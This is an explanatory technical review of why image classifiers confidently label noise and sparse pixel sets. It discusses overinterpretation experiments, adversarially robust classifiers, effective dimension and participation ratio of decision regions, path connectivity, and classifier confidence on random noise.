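A different experiment starts with a real photograph and removes almost everything. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, wanted to know how few pixels a network needs to stay confident. Their procedure for CIFAR-10 goes like this:

1. Run the photograph through the network and note the predicted class.
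2. Find the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence in that class the least, and replace it with the average value for the dataset.
3. Repeat until few pixels are left. The last ones to go are those the prediction depends on most.

Testing every pixel would take too long on ImageNet, so they used the gradient to choose which pixels to remove, many at a time.

On average, the CIFAR-10 networks needed less than 5% of a photograph's pixels, or about 50 scattered pixels out of 1,024, to stay at least 99% confident. They were slightly more confident in these pixels alone than in the full photographs. Four people who tried to classify images with only 5% of their pixels got 19.2% right, compared with 10% for guessing and roughly 94% for people on whole CIFAR-10 images. These would ordinarily count as fooling images, but every remaining pixel came from a real picture of the class.

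Carter and colleagues then asked whether the dots hold information about the class or merely trigger one overconfident network. They trained new networks on nothing but the dots and tested them on dots from unseen photographs. These are the results for ResNet18, one of their three network designs:

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 95.2% |
| Full | Selected 5% | 94.8% |
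| Full | Random 5% | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 95.0% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 51.3% |

A network trained without any full photographs classified the dots as accurately as the original network classified full photographs. On ImageNet, a network trained on 10% of each photograph's pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for a standard network of the same design on full photographs. Carter and colleagues conclude that the dots are valid statistical signals, even though they mean nothing to people.

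That conclusion is probably a little too strong. The procedure uses the first network's prediction to choose which pixels to keep, even in the test photographs. The positions of those pixels can therefore reveal the prediction, and a new network may learn to infer the answer from the positions instead of from the photograph's content. Randomly chosen pixels don't have this problem, and they still allowed 51.3% accuracy, five times the rate for guessing. So scattered pixels contain a good deal of class information, but the 95.0% figure may overstate how much.

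The dots also transfer badly between already trained networks. One ResNet18 classified its own dots with 94.8% accuracy. On the same dots, a second ResNet18 with different starting weights reached 25.8%, and networks of two other designs reached 29.2% and 27.5%. Many different sets of pixels seem to be enough for classification, and each network relies on its own set.

This makes the two explanations harder to separate. The patterns can be real, in that they predict the class in new photographs, even if chance in training determines which of them a given network uses. A fooling image built from such patterns would contain features of the class but might fool only one network and no people.

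Some of the ImageNet pixel subsets are easier to interpret. For a photograph of a giant panda, the pixels that kept the network confident included bamboo. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they lay in the sky. Bamboo is a partial feature of panda photographs, though not part of a panda, so training a classifier only to match labels rewards using it.

### Recognisable images from the same search

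If ordinary networks rely on patterns that people can't see, training a network to ignore some of those patterns should change what gradient ascent finds. Adversarial training does roughly this. Ordinary training lowers the average loss $L(x, y)$ over photographs *x* with labels *y*. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss that any small change could cause:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y)$$

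At each training step, an inner search looks for the small change $\delta$ to a photograph that most increases the network's loss, and the network then learns to classify the altered photograph correctly. This penalizes reliance on faint patterns that could switch the label, even when they predict the class well.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, ran gradient ascent on a ResNet-50 trained this way. For each class they started from a random image with the average colours and layout of that class, and solved

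$$\text{minimise } L(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the starting image and *y* is the target class. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this is the same as raising the logarithm of the confidence. The method adjusts pixels directly and has no blurring, generator or other aid to realism. It nevertheless produced varied and clearly recognisable pictures, from a network that classified only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

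The Inception Score, a standard measure of generated images, rises when a separate classifier is confident and the images are varied. The pictures scored 259, above the 233 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, but below the 332 of real photographs. They did much worse than BigGAN's on another measure, which compares generated images statistically with real ones (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues explain the mismatch by saying that their pictures are a kind of adversarial example, and such images tend to transfer to other classifiers. The high score is partly due to this transfer, so it shouldn't count as proof that the pictures are realistic.

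The starting images helped too, since they already had the colours of the class. But they weren't essential. The same search turned rough sketches of animals into realistic images and gave photographs of one class the features of another.

Other comparisons suggest that the classifier determines whether the images contain features of the class. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) shows images after large changes towards a target class on three kinds of network. The changed images resemble the class for an adversarially trained network and for one made robust by smoothing its predictions over random noise, but not for an ordinary network. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) likewise describes the same maximisation as adding meaningful features when the classifier is robust and making meaningless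 changes when it is ordinary.

Here the search stays the same, and changing the classifier turns the pictures from noise into animals. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* instead kept the models the same and made the pictures recognisable with a search that favoured broad shapes. Unrecognisable images therefore require both a search that can make fine patterns and a classifier that gives them high scores.

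A robust network does not necessarily classify images as people do. Carter and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network also stayed confident on small, meaningless sets of pixels. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments by Golan and colleagues, who searched for images on which two networks confidently disagreed. People tended to agree with the robust network when only one was robust, but when both were, the images were often unrecognisable.

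Reznik and colleagues applied the same idea to four adversarially trained ImageNet networks. They searched BigGAN's inputs, so every image contained object-like forms, and made 1,008 images that two networks put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network's labels matched theirs between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's answer at least 85% of the time.

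The near-chance figure is less damning than it sounds, because the average over all four networks has to be about 50%. The two networks always disagree, so whichever label a person picks will match only one of them. One network could still have matched people's choices much more often than the others, but none did.

The stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks that resisted adversarial examples better did not agree with people more often. Adversarial training evidently makes the features more visible to people, but networks and people still often disagree about the classes.

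### Do scattered dots contain features?

Nearly blank images are the hardest case for the partial-feature explanation. Kumano and colleagues argue that earlier fooling images, on close inspection, still contain characteristic features of the target that a network could be reacting to, so they set out to make images without any such pattern, locally or globally. Five coloured pixels on a black background can't show a horse's legs or the texture of its coat, but VGG16 was as confident in them as in a good photograph.

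The images from SPOOF could more easily contain a pattern. They have roughly 620 to 1,820 altered dots on average, depending on the network, which is enough to form a faint texture or a rough arrangement of colours. Gupta and colleagues call the dots non-semantic, and they look that way to a person.

Sparse changes to photographs sometimes have a visible connection to the class. According to *SparseFool* (2018), when a search changed a few pixels to make a network classify an image as "deer", the altered pixels gathered around the animal's head and resembled antlers. The changes fooled other networks only to some extent. This result may not apply to searches that start from a black canvas, because the photograph already contained a head where antlers could be added.

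There is also evidence that a pattern can carry class information people cannot see. Researchers have altered photographs so that a network mislabels them, then trained a new network on the altered photographs with the wrong labels. The new network could classify ordinary photographs correctly, so it must have learned something true about the classes from changes that look like noise. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* proves, for a simplified network with one hidden layer, that even changes to a few pixels can contain enough information for this. The proof assumes that the training images, treated as vectors, are all at right angles to one another, which is not true of real photographs.

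Sparse fooling images might therefore contain features in this statistical sense, but it's hard to believe that five dots contain any that a person would accept as part of a horse. Two tests could settle much of the question for SPOOF. If the dots carry real features, other networks should often give them the same labels, and a network trained only on dot images should do better than chance on photographs. Both tests should fail if the dots instead exploit accidents of one set of weights. Gupta and colleagues don't report results for either test.

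## What do the searches reveal about the shape of decision regions?

A classifier's decision regions together fill image space, so they must extend far beyond its training data. On MNIST, at least one of the ten regions must contain a tenth or more of all possible images, whereas the training set contains only a tiny fraction of them. Nguyen and colleagues based their main explanation of fooling images on this mismatch. A network trained to tell classes apart only has to draw boundaries between them, so the region it assigns to a class may be much larger than the part its training examples occupy. The researchers suggested that a synthetic image deep inside such a region can get high confidence even if it is far from any photograph.

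Counting guarantees large decision regions, but not large high-confidence regions. A classifier could label all static "5" with a confidence of 0.11, and none of that static would count as a fooling image. The 2015 account therefore depends on how confident the classifier is far from its training data, and the searches provide only partial evidence about that.

### Existence, reach, extent and connection

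A high-confidence region exists if the classifier's confidence exceeds the threshold for at least one image. It is easy to reach if a search from an ordinary starting point finds it quickly. Its extent is the amount of image space it takes up, and it is connected if a continuous path within it can join any two of its images.

A region can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose confidence is the height of a landscape. A tiny spot at the top of a broad, smooth hill is easy to reach but has almost no extent. A large plateau surrounded by flat ground is hard to reach because the flat ground has no slope to follow. Two large plateaus separated by a valley have plenty of extent but are not connected.

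### What each search shows

A successful gradient ascent shows that a path of rising confidence leads from the starting image to one the network classifies confidently. One success is little evidence about other starting points, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, repeated the search from many images of random pixels. They tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, each with ten classes, and kept all pixel values in the valid range. The search reached 90% confidence for 178 of the 180 combinations of network and class. Some searches needed momentum or added noise, mostly on networks trained to resist adversarial examples, so the path was not always smooth. They excluded networks whose gradients are misleading.

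Single-pixel climbing shows that the search doesn't need to follow a carefully chosen direction through all 150,528 dimensions. Each change Gupta and colleagues made with SPOOF moved the image along only one axis. Even if every pixel SPOOF altered for ViT-B/16 had gone from black to white, the image would have moved at most 74 units on average, where one unit is the full range of one value. Two random images are typically about 158 units apart. Nearly all of the 1,000 classes therefore have a high-confidence region that comes fairly close to the black image.

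CPPN search shows that a restricted family of images is enough. A CPPN with 50 weights can draw only a 50-dimensional family, which forms a thin, curved sheet in image space. Evolution adds nodes, so it explores many such sheets, but together they still leave out nearly all static. These are the shares of ImageNet classes that each search reached with 50,000 queries per class:

| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
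|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN | 98.72% | 97.12% | 99.68% |
| Direct | 99.14% | 96.44% | 100% |
| SPOOF | 89.12% | 96.04% | 100% |

"Reached" must mean that the target became the top label, whatever its confidence. With a smaller budget, the direct encoding succeeded for 65.4% of classes on AlexNet although its median confidence was only 25.89%, which would be impossible if success required 50% confidence. The table therefore shows that the searches enter almost every decision region, and the confidence scores show how far they get into the high-confidence part. The CPPN sheets are full of edges and repeated shapes, which image classifiers respond to, so they are not a random sample of thin sheets.

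MAP-Elites keeps the highest-scoring image it has found for every class, so one run shows whether fooling images exist for nearly all classes or only a few unusual ones.

None of these searches measures the volume of a decision region. If only one image in 10<sup>20</sup> were a confident "starfish", random sampling would almost never find one, but a search might do so in seconds because it looks for rare points. Gupta and colleagues conclude from the quick successes on ViT-B/16 that confident solutions are abundant in noise. Their results show that such solutions are easy to reach from a blank or noisy image, but the solutions could still be extremely rare.

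### Cutting image space into random slices

In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) confined gradient ascent to random flat slices of image space. They measured how many dimensions a slice needs to reliably meet a class's high-confidence region, which gives a rough indication of the region's extent.

The method relies on a rule about flat sets, which is easiest to see in an ordinary room. A line has one dimension, a plane has two and the room has three. Two random lines almost always miss each other, as one passes in front of the other. A random line and a random plane almost always meet, at a single point (the exception is when they are exactly parallel). Two random planes meet along a whole line. In general, random flat sets *A* and *B* in a space of *D* dimensions meet if

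$$d_A + d_B \geq D$$

and what they share has $d_A + d_B - D$ dimensions.

We can therefore find the dimension of a hidden flat set by cutting the room at random. If random lines miss the set but random planes hit it, the smallest slice that works has two dimensions, so the set has 3 − 2 = 1 dimension and must be a line.

For CIFAR-10, the space has 3,072 dimensions and the hidden set is the region where confidence in the target class exceeds a threshold. The method goes like this:

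1. Choose a training image $X_0$ that does not belong to the target class.
2. Choose *d* random directions at right angles to one another, and make them the rows of a matrix *M*.
3. Restrict the search to images of the form $X = X_0 + \theta M$, where $\theta$ is a list of *d* numbers.
4. Starting from $\theta = 0$, use the gradient to raise the logarithm of the target's confidence, and record the highest confidence reached.
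5. Repeat ten times with new starting images and directions, then do the same for other values of *d*.
6. Fit an S-shaped curve to the results and find the dimension $d^*$ at which it crosses 50%. The estimated dimension of the region is $3072 - d^*$.

A slice is like a panel of sliders, each of which adds or subtracts one fixed pattern of static. The search rarely makes much progress with only a few sliders, but it can produce any image with all 3,072.

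Fort and colleagues chose a 50% confidence threshold because no other class can have a higher confidence once one class reaches it. This is a low threshold for a fooling image. Regions with a higher threshold lie inside the 50% region, so their estimated dimensions cannot be larger.

For a ResNet with more than 90% test accuracy, the estimated dimension was above 3,000 for all ten classes, so fewer than 72 random sliders were enough to make the network classify a picture of something else as, for example, a "truck" with 50% confidence. A second network, trained from different starting weights, gave similar results, as did a vision transformer, which has a very different design.

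### What the effective dimension measures

These figures are what Fort and colleagues call the *effective dimension*, which depends on how wide the region looks from the starting image. In the ordinary sense, a region with even one image above the threshold has all 3,072 dimensions. This is because confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so any image above the threshold has a tiny ball of other images around it that are also above the threshold.

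Every slice passes through $X_0$ and extends without limit, so it hits the region if it contains any direction that leads there from $X_0$. The distance to the region doesn't matter. A small region nearby and a large one far away can span the same directions from $X_0$, and the method then gives them the same effective dimension.

The mathematics behind this is Gordon's "escape through a mesh" theorem. Let *S* be the set of directions from $X_0$ that lead to the region, each written as an arrow of length one, and let *g* be a list of *D* independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The Gaussian width of *S* is

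$$w(S) = \mathbb{E} \max_{s \in S} \, g \cdot s$$

which is how well the best-aligned direction in *S* matches a random arrow, on average. If *S* contains every direction, one of them matches *g* perfectly, and *w* is the typical length of *g*, or about $\sqrt{D}$. If *S* contains only one direction, positive and negative matches average out to zero. According to the theorem, a random slice of dimension *d* will probably miss the region if *w* is well below $\sqrt{D-d}$. Slices that reliably hit it therefore imply that $w^2$ is at least about $D - d$, and Fort and colleagues define the effective dimension as $w^2$. A search may also miss a region that its slice does meet, which would make the estimate too low.

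An effective dimension of 3,000 out of 3,072 doesn't mean that the region fills nearly all of the space, because ten regions that don't overlap can't each fill 98% of it.

A region with a high effective dimension might still fill very little of the space, as a round region shows. In a space of dimension *D*, a random slice of dimension *d* comes within an angle $\alpha$ of any chosen direction, where $\cos \alpha \approx \sqrt{d/D}$. With 72 dimensions out of 3,072, the angle is about 81°, so a round region has an effective dimension of 3,000 if it covers every direction within 81° of its centre. In three dimensions, such a region would cover most of a hemisphere. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all directions are within a few degrees of a right angle to any given one, so only about one random direction in 10<sup>17</sup> would lead to the region. Real high-confidence regions are surely not round,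 but the example shows that a region can be easy to hit with a random 72-dimensional slice and almost impossible to hit with a single random direction.

Some of the confident points may have pixels darker than black or brighter than white, because the formula puts no limit on the sliders and Fort and colleagues describe no step that keeps pixel values in the valid range. Ordinary clipping would not fix this, since it would usually push the image off its slice. An estimate restricted to valid images could be lower, perhaps a lot lower if the search often moves far.

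The same uncertainty affects a result that would otherwise help explain single-pixel climbing. Fort and colleagues also tried slices in which each slider controls one value of one pixel. These slices needed somewhat more dimensions to reach a given confidence, but the increase was small compared with the full 3,072, and it disappeared once each slider controlled a few values. A small random selection of pixel values is therefore nearly as useful to a search as the same number of whole-image patterns. SPOOF is better evidence for valid images, because it draws every new value from the valid range.

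### More data, wider networks and ensembles

The effective dimension changes with how a network is trained:

| Change | Effective dimension | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| More training images | Rises | Rises |
| Random labels in place of correct ones | Falls | Falls to chance |
| Wider layers | Rises | Rises |
| Averaging several networks | Falls | Rises |

The training sets ranged from 250 images to all 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set, and each network learned its set perfectly. With few images, the regions had a low effective dimension. The dimension rose with every increase in the number of images, and again when the researchers added altered copies of the images. They suggest that extra examples may join separate regions, but they did not test this.

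This result is some evidence against the hope from 2015 that larger datasets might make networks harder to fool. On CIFAR-10, more data made it easier for a search with a fixed number of degrees of freedom to find an image that the network confidently assigned to a class. That doesn't settle the question for ImageNet, but training on more photographs of the same ten classes evidently didn't stop the network from being confident about images that weren't close to photographs.

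A network can memorise a training set with random labels, but there is no pattern to learn. When a network was trained this way, the search needed considerably larger slices to find confident images. High-confidence regions are therefore easy to find partly because the network has learned something real about the classes, which fits the evidence that noise-like patterns can contain class information.

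Ensembles are the exception to the link between accuracy and effective dimension. An ensemble is most confident where its members agree, which is roughly where their regions overlap. In three dimensions, a plane is one dimension short of the full space, and two planes overlap in a line, which is two short. Similarly, if one network's region is 30 dimensions short of 3,072, the overlap of two such regions should be about 60 short. Adding the shortfalls this way fitted the results surprisingly well for small ensembles. It is only an approximation, because two networks can average 50% confidence when one is certain of the class and the other gives it none.

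The effective dimension also changed during training. It was low partway through, when confident images of any class were hard to find, and rose towards the end. Fort and colleagues have no explanation for the dip.

### Estimating dimension from the images a search finds

Salvatore and colleagues took a different approach. They collected many confident images of one class, each from its own random starting noise, and measured how many directions the collection spreads out in. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

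$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along the *j*-th of a set of perpendicular directions (the principal components). Three equal variances give a ratio of 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2, because one direction dominates.

| Images of one class | Participation ratio | Dimensions available |
|---|---|---|
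| CIFAR-10 photographs | About 10 | 3,072 |
| Searched noise, standard CIFAR-10 network, over 90% confidence | About 3,060 | 3,072 |
| Searched noise, most adversarially robust CIFAR-10 networks, over 90% confidence | About 250 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet photographs | About 20 | 150,528 |
| Searched noise, standard ResNet-50, over 80% confidence | Over 130,000 | 150,528 |

All of these images have valid pixel values, which removes the main doubt about the 2022 figures. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network's high-confidence region for a class fills nearly all of image space. They also conclude that this is why adversarial examples exist, because any picture of a dog is then close to the region for "cat".

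These results are good evidence that confident images of every class lie close to almost any piece of noise, but they don't show that confident images fill the space between. Uniform random noise varies equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is 3,072. If the search moves each starting image only slightly, the finished images keep the noise's spread. That seems to be what happened, since the distance from the starting noise to the finished image shrank towards zero for the networks with the highest ratios. The ratio would still be 3,060 if there were only a tiny region of confident images near each starting image and none between those regions.

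A control with CLIP supports the same conclusion. Images that CLIP matched strongly to a caption of random letters had nearly the same participation ratio as those it matched to "a photo of a bedroom", more than 135,000 in both cases. No photograph illustrates the random letters, so the spread can't come from the variety of pictures that fit a caption.

Salvatore and colleagues also tested their theory's prediction that a region with more dimensions should be closer to a random point. In a toy version, the region is a filled ellipsoid with *d* dimensions in the *D*-dimensional space. Each missing dimension adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1, to the expected squared distance. For CIFAR-10, the missing dimensions add about 509 if *d* is 20 and only 2 if *d* is 3,060. The 18 networks showed the predicted pattern. However, the test is partly circular,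 because a search that stops close to its starting noise will produce a noise-like collection with a high participation ratio whatever the region's shape.

The two studies' results for robust networks seem to conflict. In the 2022 experiments, networks with a higher effective dimension were more robust to random noise and other corruptions, such as the 15 types in a standard set. In 2026, networks that were more robust to adversarial examples had a lower participation ratio. Both results can hold because the studies measured different kinds of robustness in differently trained networks and defined dimension differently. The 90% confidence threshold may also matter, because it is much stricter for adversarially robust networks, which typically give 60% to 70% confidence to CIFAR-10 photographs they classify correctly, than for standard networks, which often give photographs 95% or more. Part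 of the drop from 3,060 to 250 might therefore come from lower confidence everywhere. Setting the threshold at each network's median confidence on photographs would be a fairer test.

The newer figure of 10 for the participation ratio of a CIFAR-10 class is more believable than the earlier figure of about 260 from Fort and colleagues, which would mean that the most robust networks match real photographs on this measure. Fort and colleagues also reported that about 98 principal components account for 90% of the variance, and in that case the ratio can't be higher than about 121.

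### Paths between images of the same class

A region's dimension doesn't determine whether the region is connected. A photograph of a puma and a square of static that a network labels "puma" might lie in the same connected piece of the "puma" region or in separate pieces.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, looked for paths between images that CaffeNet gives the same label, such that the label stays the same along the whole path. Their algorithm first tries a straight line, which is a gradual cross-fade from one image to the other. If the label changes on that line, the algorithm takes the midpoint, makes the smallest change that restores the label, and repeats the process on each half. It found a path for all 1,000 pairs they tested of each of three kinds: two photographs, a photograph and an adversarial example, and a photograph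 and random noise altered to get the same label.

The third kind of pair is the most relevant to fooling images, because it connects static with real photographs. The result covers only the label, though, so confidence along the path could be low. The regions are also not convex, so a straight line between two points in the same region can leave it. About 80% of mixtures of two photographs with the same label kept that label, but mixtures of five or more usually didn't.

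Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, set a much stricter standard. They looked for paths along which the network stays almost certain. The name comes from earlier work on the weights of networks, where researchers had found that separately trained solutions are often connected by paths of low loss. Vrabel and colleagues kept the weights fixed and varied the image. To connect images A and C of the same class, they did the following:

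1. Mix A and C in 1,000 different proportions, from all A to all C, and compute the network's loss for the class on each mixture.
2. Find the mixture with the highest loss, B.
3. Use gradient descent to lower the loss at B, allowing only changes at right angles to the line from A to C, so that the image can't simply slide back towards either end. Call the result B′.
4. Check the loss along the two straight lines from A to B′ and from B′ to C.
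5. If the loss is still too high somewhere, repeat the procedure on that part of the path.

The loss is minus the logarithm of the confidence, so the limit of 0.001 corresponds to a confidence of 99.9%. For photographs that GoogLeNet classified with near-certainty, one detour was generally enough, and B′ looked almost identical to B. The largest change to any pixel was between 1% and 5% of the brightest pixel value.

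Adversarial examples were harder to connect to photographs. The researchers compared 5,000 pairs of photographs with 5,000 pairs of a photograph and an adversarial example. For each pair, they measured the lowest confidence along the straight line between the two images, as a percentage of the confidence at the less confident end. The median was about 63% for two photographs and about 0.5% for a photograph and an adversarial example. In the example they describe, confidence still fell sharply along a path with a single detour, but repeating the procedure removed these drops. That adversarial example was therefore in the same high-confidence region as the photographs, but the path connecting them was more winding.

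They also connected two synthetic images that GoogLeNet classified as "golf ball" with almost no loss. One partly resembled golf balls, and the other was a fooling image with a fine, noise-like pattern. The path between them needed only one detour, and the loss along it stayed far below the limit. This is the most direct evidence that a fooling image can belong to the same high-confidence region as a more recognisable image of its class, although it comes from a single pair that they chose for its contrast.

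Two large parts of a region might also be joined by a corridor so narrow that a slight change to any image in it would lower the confidence. The checks cover a few hundred points along each path, so a sudden drop in confidence between them is unlikely but possible. A mixture of two valid images is always valid because each of its pixel values lies between those of the originals, but the detour through B′ could leave the valid range.

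### Why the paths might exist

Vrabel and colleagues think the regions are connected mostly because the space has so many dimensions. They draw on percolation theory, which describes when randomly filled cells in a grid join into large clusters. On a flat square grid, about 59% of the cells have to be filled before a cluster stretches across it. In more dimensions, each cell has more neighbours, so a much smaller share has to be filled. A cube in 3,072 dimensions shares a face with 6,144 others. Even if only one cube in 1,000 is filled, each has about six filled neighbours through which a path can continue.

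To apply this to a network, they divide input space into cubes so small that the output hardly changes within one. Cubes with similar outputs count as filled, and a chain of filled cubes forms a path. They conjecture that in an untrained network, almost any two random inputs with similar outputs are connected, with exceptions that become exponentially rare as the number of dimensions grows. As a check, they made two inputs that an untrained ResNet18 classified with confidence and connected them with a path of four straight segments, along which the loss stayed below 0.001.

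Vrabel and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their argument, which is a sketch of a proof. It treats the cubes as independent, whereas neighbouring inputs to a network usually have similar outputs. They expect this similarity to make connection more likely. A more important limitation for fooling images is that the conjecture concerns inputs drawn at random, while a search looks for outputs that random inputs may almost never produce, so "filled" cubes could be far rarer than one in 1,000. The argument also does not cover trained networks. They speculate that training favours simple functions, which would explain why the paths between photographs are nearly straight.

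### Holes and islands

A connected region may have a hole through it, like a ring. A loop that goes around the hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the region. A connected region in which every loop can shrink to a point is called simply connected.

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested this on six ImageNet networks, including ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. They took four photographs with the same predicted label, joined them into a loop using the path method from 2017, and tried to stretch a surface across the loop. Wherever part of the surface had the wrong label, their algorithm divided that part into four smaller patches and adjusted the new corners until they had the right label. The algorithm stopped when every patch either passed a check of sampled points or was smaller than about half a brightness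 level per pixel.

The algorithm filled all 6,000 loops. To check that it could fail, the researchers also ran it on an artificial region with a known hole. It correctly left the loop unfilled when the hole's radius was at least the smallest patch size, but missed the hole when the radius was half that or less. When they sampled two finished surfaces more densely, 8,444 of 8,450 points had the right label. The corners of the loops were all photographs and the test used only labels, so it gives little evidence about holes in the high-confidence part of a region or in the parts made up of static. The adjusted images could also have pixel values outside the valid range.

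Regions that look separate in a two-dimensional slice of image space, or close to one image, may join up elsewhere, just as a flat cut through a horseshoe can give two separate pieces. *Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) estimated that there are about 10<sup>100</sup> high-confidence regions around a single image, give or take many powers of ten. It also presented two-dimensional slices in which chosen classes spell out words, with each letter forming a separate region. Both results may therefore be compatible with the evidence that decision regions are connected.

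Successful path searches can't rule out disconnected pieces of a decision region, because they only test images that somebody has found. A 2018 theorem by Quynh Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein does rule them out for some networks. As *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) restates it, every decision region is connected if no layer is wider than the one before it, starting from the input, and the network meets some technical conditions on its weights and units. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) adds that, in a similar setting, every decision region is either empty or stretches to infinity.

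Standard image classifiers don't meet the width condition. For example, the first layer of ResNet-50 turns 150,528 input values into 802,816, so the theorem can't be used to determine whether its decision regions have disconnected parts.

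## Why can a classifier be confident about noise?

Training constrains a classifier's outputs only on and near its training images. Noise images are far from these, so the classifier's outputs on them are a by-product of what it learned from the training images. In piecewise linear networks, the gaps between logits tend to keep growing with distance from the training data, and larger gaps produce higher confidence. This explains much of the confidence in noise, but it applies less well to transformers.

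### Raw noise and searched noise

A classifier that is confident about raw noise, meaning unaltered random pixels, is confident about noise in general. Searched noise is random pixels that a search has altered to raise the classifier's confidence, so high confidence in it might come only from rare exceptions that the search found.

For *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Half of their noise images were uniformly random pixels, and half were training images with the pixels shuffled. They blurred every noise image and stretched its contrast back to the full range, which produced soft blotches instead of sharp static.

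To make searched noise, they took 200 gradient steps from each noise image and let each pixel value move by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The search raised the confidence of whichever class could go highest. These are the average top confidences for ordinarily trained networks:

| Dataset | Real test images | Raw noise | Searched noise | Raw noise above the confidence that 95% of test images exceed |
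|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.000 | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 1.000 | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 92.8% |

The search reached near-certainty on every dataset, but confidence in raw noise varied a lot. On MNIST, average confidence in noise was 0.463, well above the 0.1 that an even split across the ten digits would give, but a threshold that 95% of real digits exceed still excluded virtually all the noise. CIFAR-100 has a lower average for noise than CIFAR-10 but a worse result in the last column, because the network is also less confident about real photographs.

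An earlier test by Goodfellow and colleagues used sharper and stronger noise, with every value drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They counted a confidence above 50% in any class as an error:

| Classifier | Noise samples above 50% | Average confidence in those |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, maxout network | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| MNIST, maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output for each class | 68% | 87.9% |
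| MNIST, softmax regression (no hidden layers) | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout network | 93.4% | 84.4% |

A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so a maxout network is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network. Replacing the softmax with separate outputs reduced the errors, but most remained. Softmax regression did better than the deep network but still failed on most samples, so the problem can occur without depth.

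None of the MNIST samples was a possible image. A value from this distribution falls between 0 and 1 only 34% of the time, and the chance that all 784 values in a sample do is about 1 in 10<sup>366</sup>. A typical sample is as far from the black image as a solid white image is. On CIFAR-10, the researchers preprocessed the photographs to have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the noise was probably about twice as spread out as the network's usual input.

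Later work often keeps noise in the valid range. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) describes a test set of normally distributed noise with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, clipped to between 0 and 1. Clipping sets about 62% of the values to exactly 0 or 1.

On MNIST, the maxout network's top confidence must have averaged about 0.92 over all its noise samples, twice the 0.463 in the later study. The networks, their training and the noise all differed, so we can't tell which mattered most, but the comparison does show that confidence in noise is not a fixed property of a dataset or a kind of network.

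These networks classify small images, and their scores may not carry over to current ImageNet models. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested ImageNet models on synthetic images that look nothing like photographs, some of which could resemble the output of a broken camera. Many methods for detecting unfamiliar images missed them, particularly those that worked well on natural photographs. The vision transformer and the ResNet-50 compared in the paper gave 95% of real ImageNet images a confidence above 38%, so an image of noise could pass as a real one with a confidence far below 99%.

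### What training leaves open

The usual training loss is an average over the training images, so it doesn't depend on the network's output for an image of static. Two networks can have the same loss, and even the same accuracy on new photographs, while one classifies static with a confidence of 0.1 and the other with 0.99.

The edges of MNIST images provide a simple example. In a fully connected network, each training update to a first-layer weight is proportional to the value of the pixel it multiplies. Some edge pixels are black, with a value of zero, in every training image, so their weights keep their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them. These weights rarely affect the output for test digits, which are nearly always black at the same pixels, but they do affect it for a noise image, which has bright pixels there.

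A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so it has no separate weights for the corners. It can still respond strongly to combinations of neighbouring pixels that hardly vary in photographs but vary freely in noise.

The labels that classifiers give to noise also suggest that their response is accidental. Goodfellow and colleagues found that 45.3% of the maxout network's confident mistakes on MNIST were 5s and none were 8s. Their CIFAR-10 network had a similar bias towards frogs.

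The labels are probably uneven in part because different noise images produce similar responses in a convolutional network. Suppose a filter's response to noise is random at each position, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A ReLU replaces the negative responses with zero, so they no longer cancel the positive ones, and the average over all positions is about 0.40. With 1,024 independent positions, that average varies by only about 0.02 between noise images. If every filter behaves this way, all noise images produce similar values in the later layers and tend to get the same label. Maxout units, which keep the largest of several sums, should have a similar effect. Ordinary training doesn't determine whether that shared label is "frog" or how confident the network is in it.

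### How small changes add up

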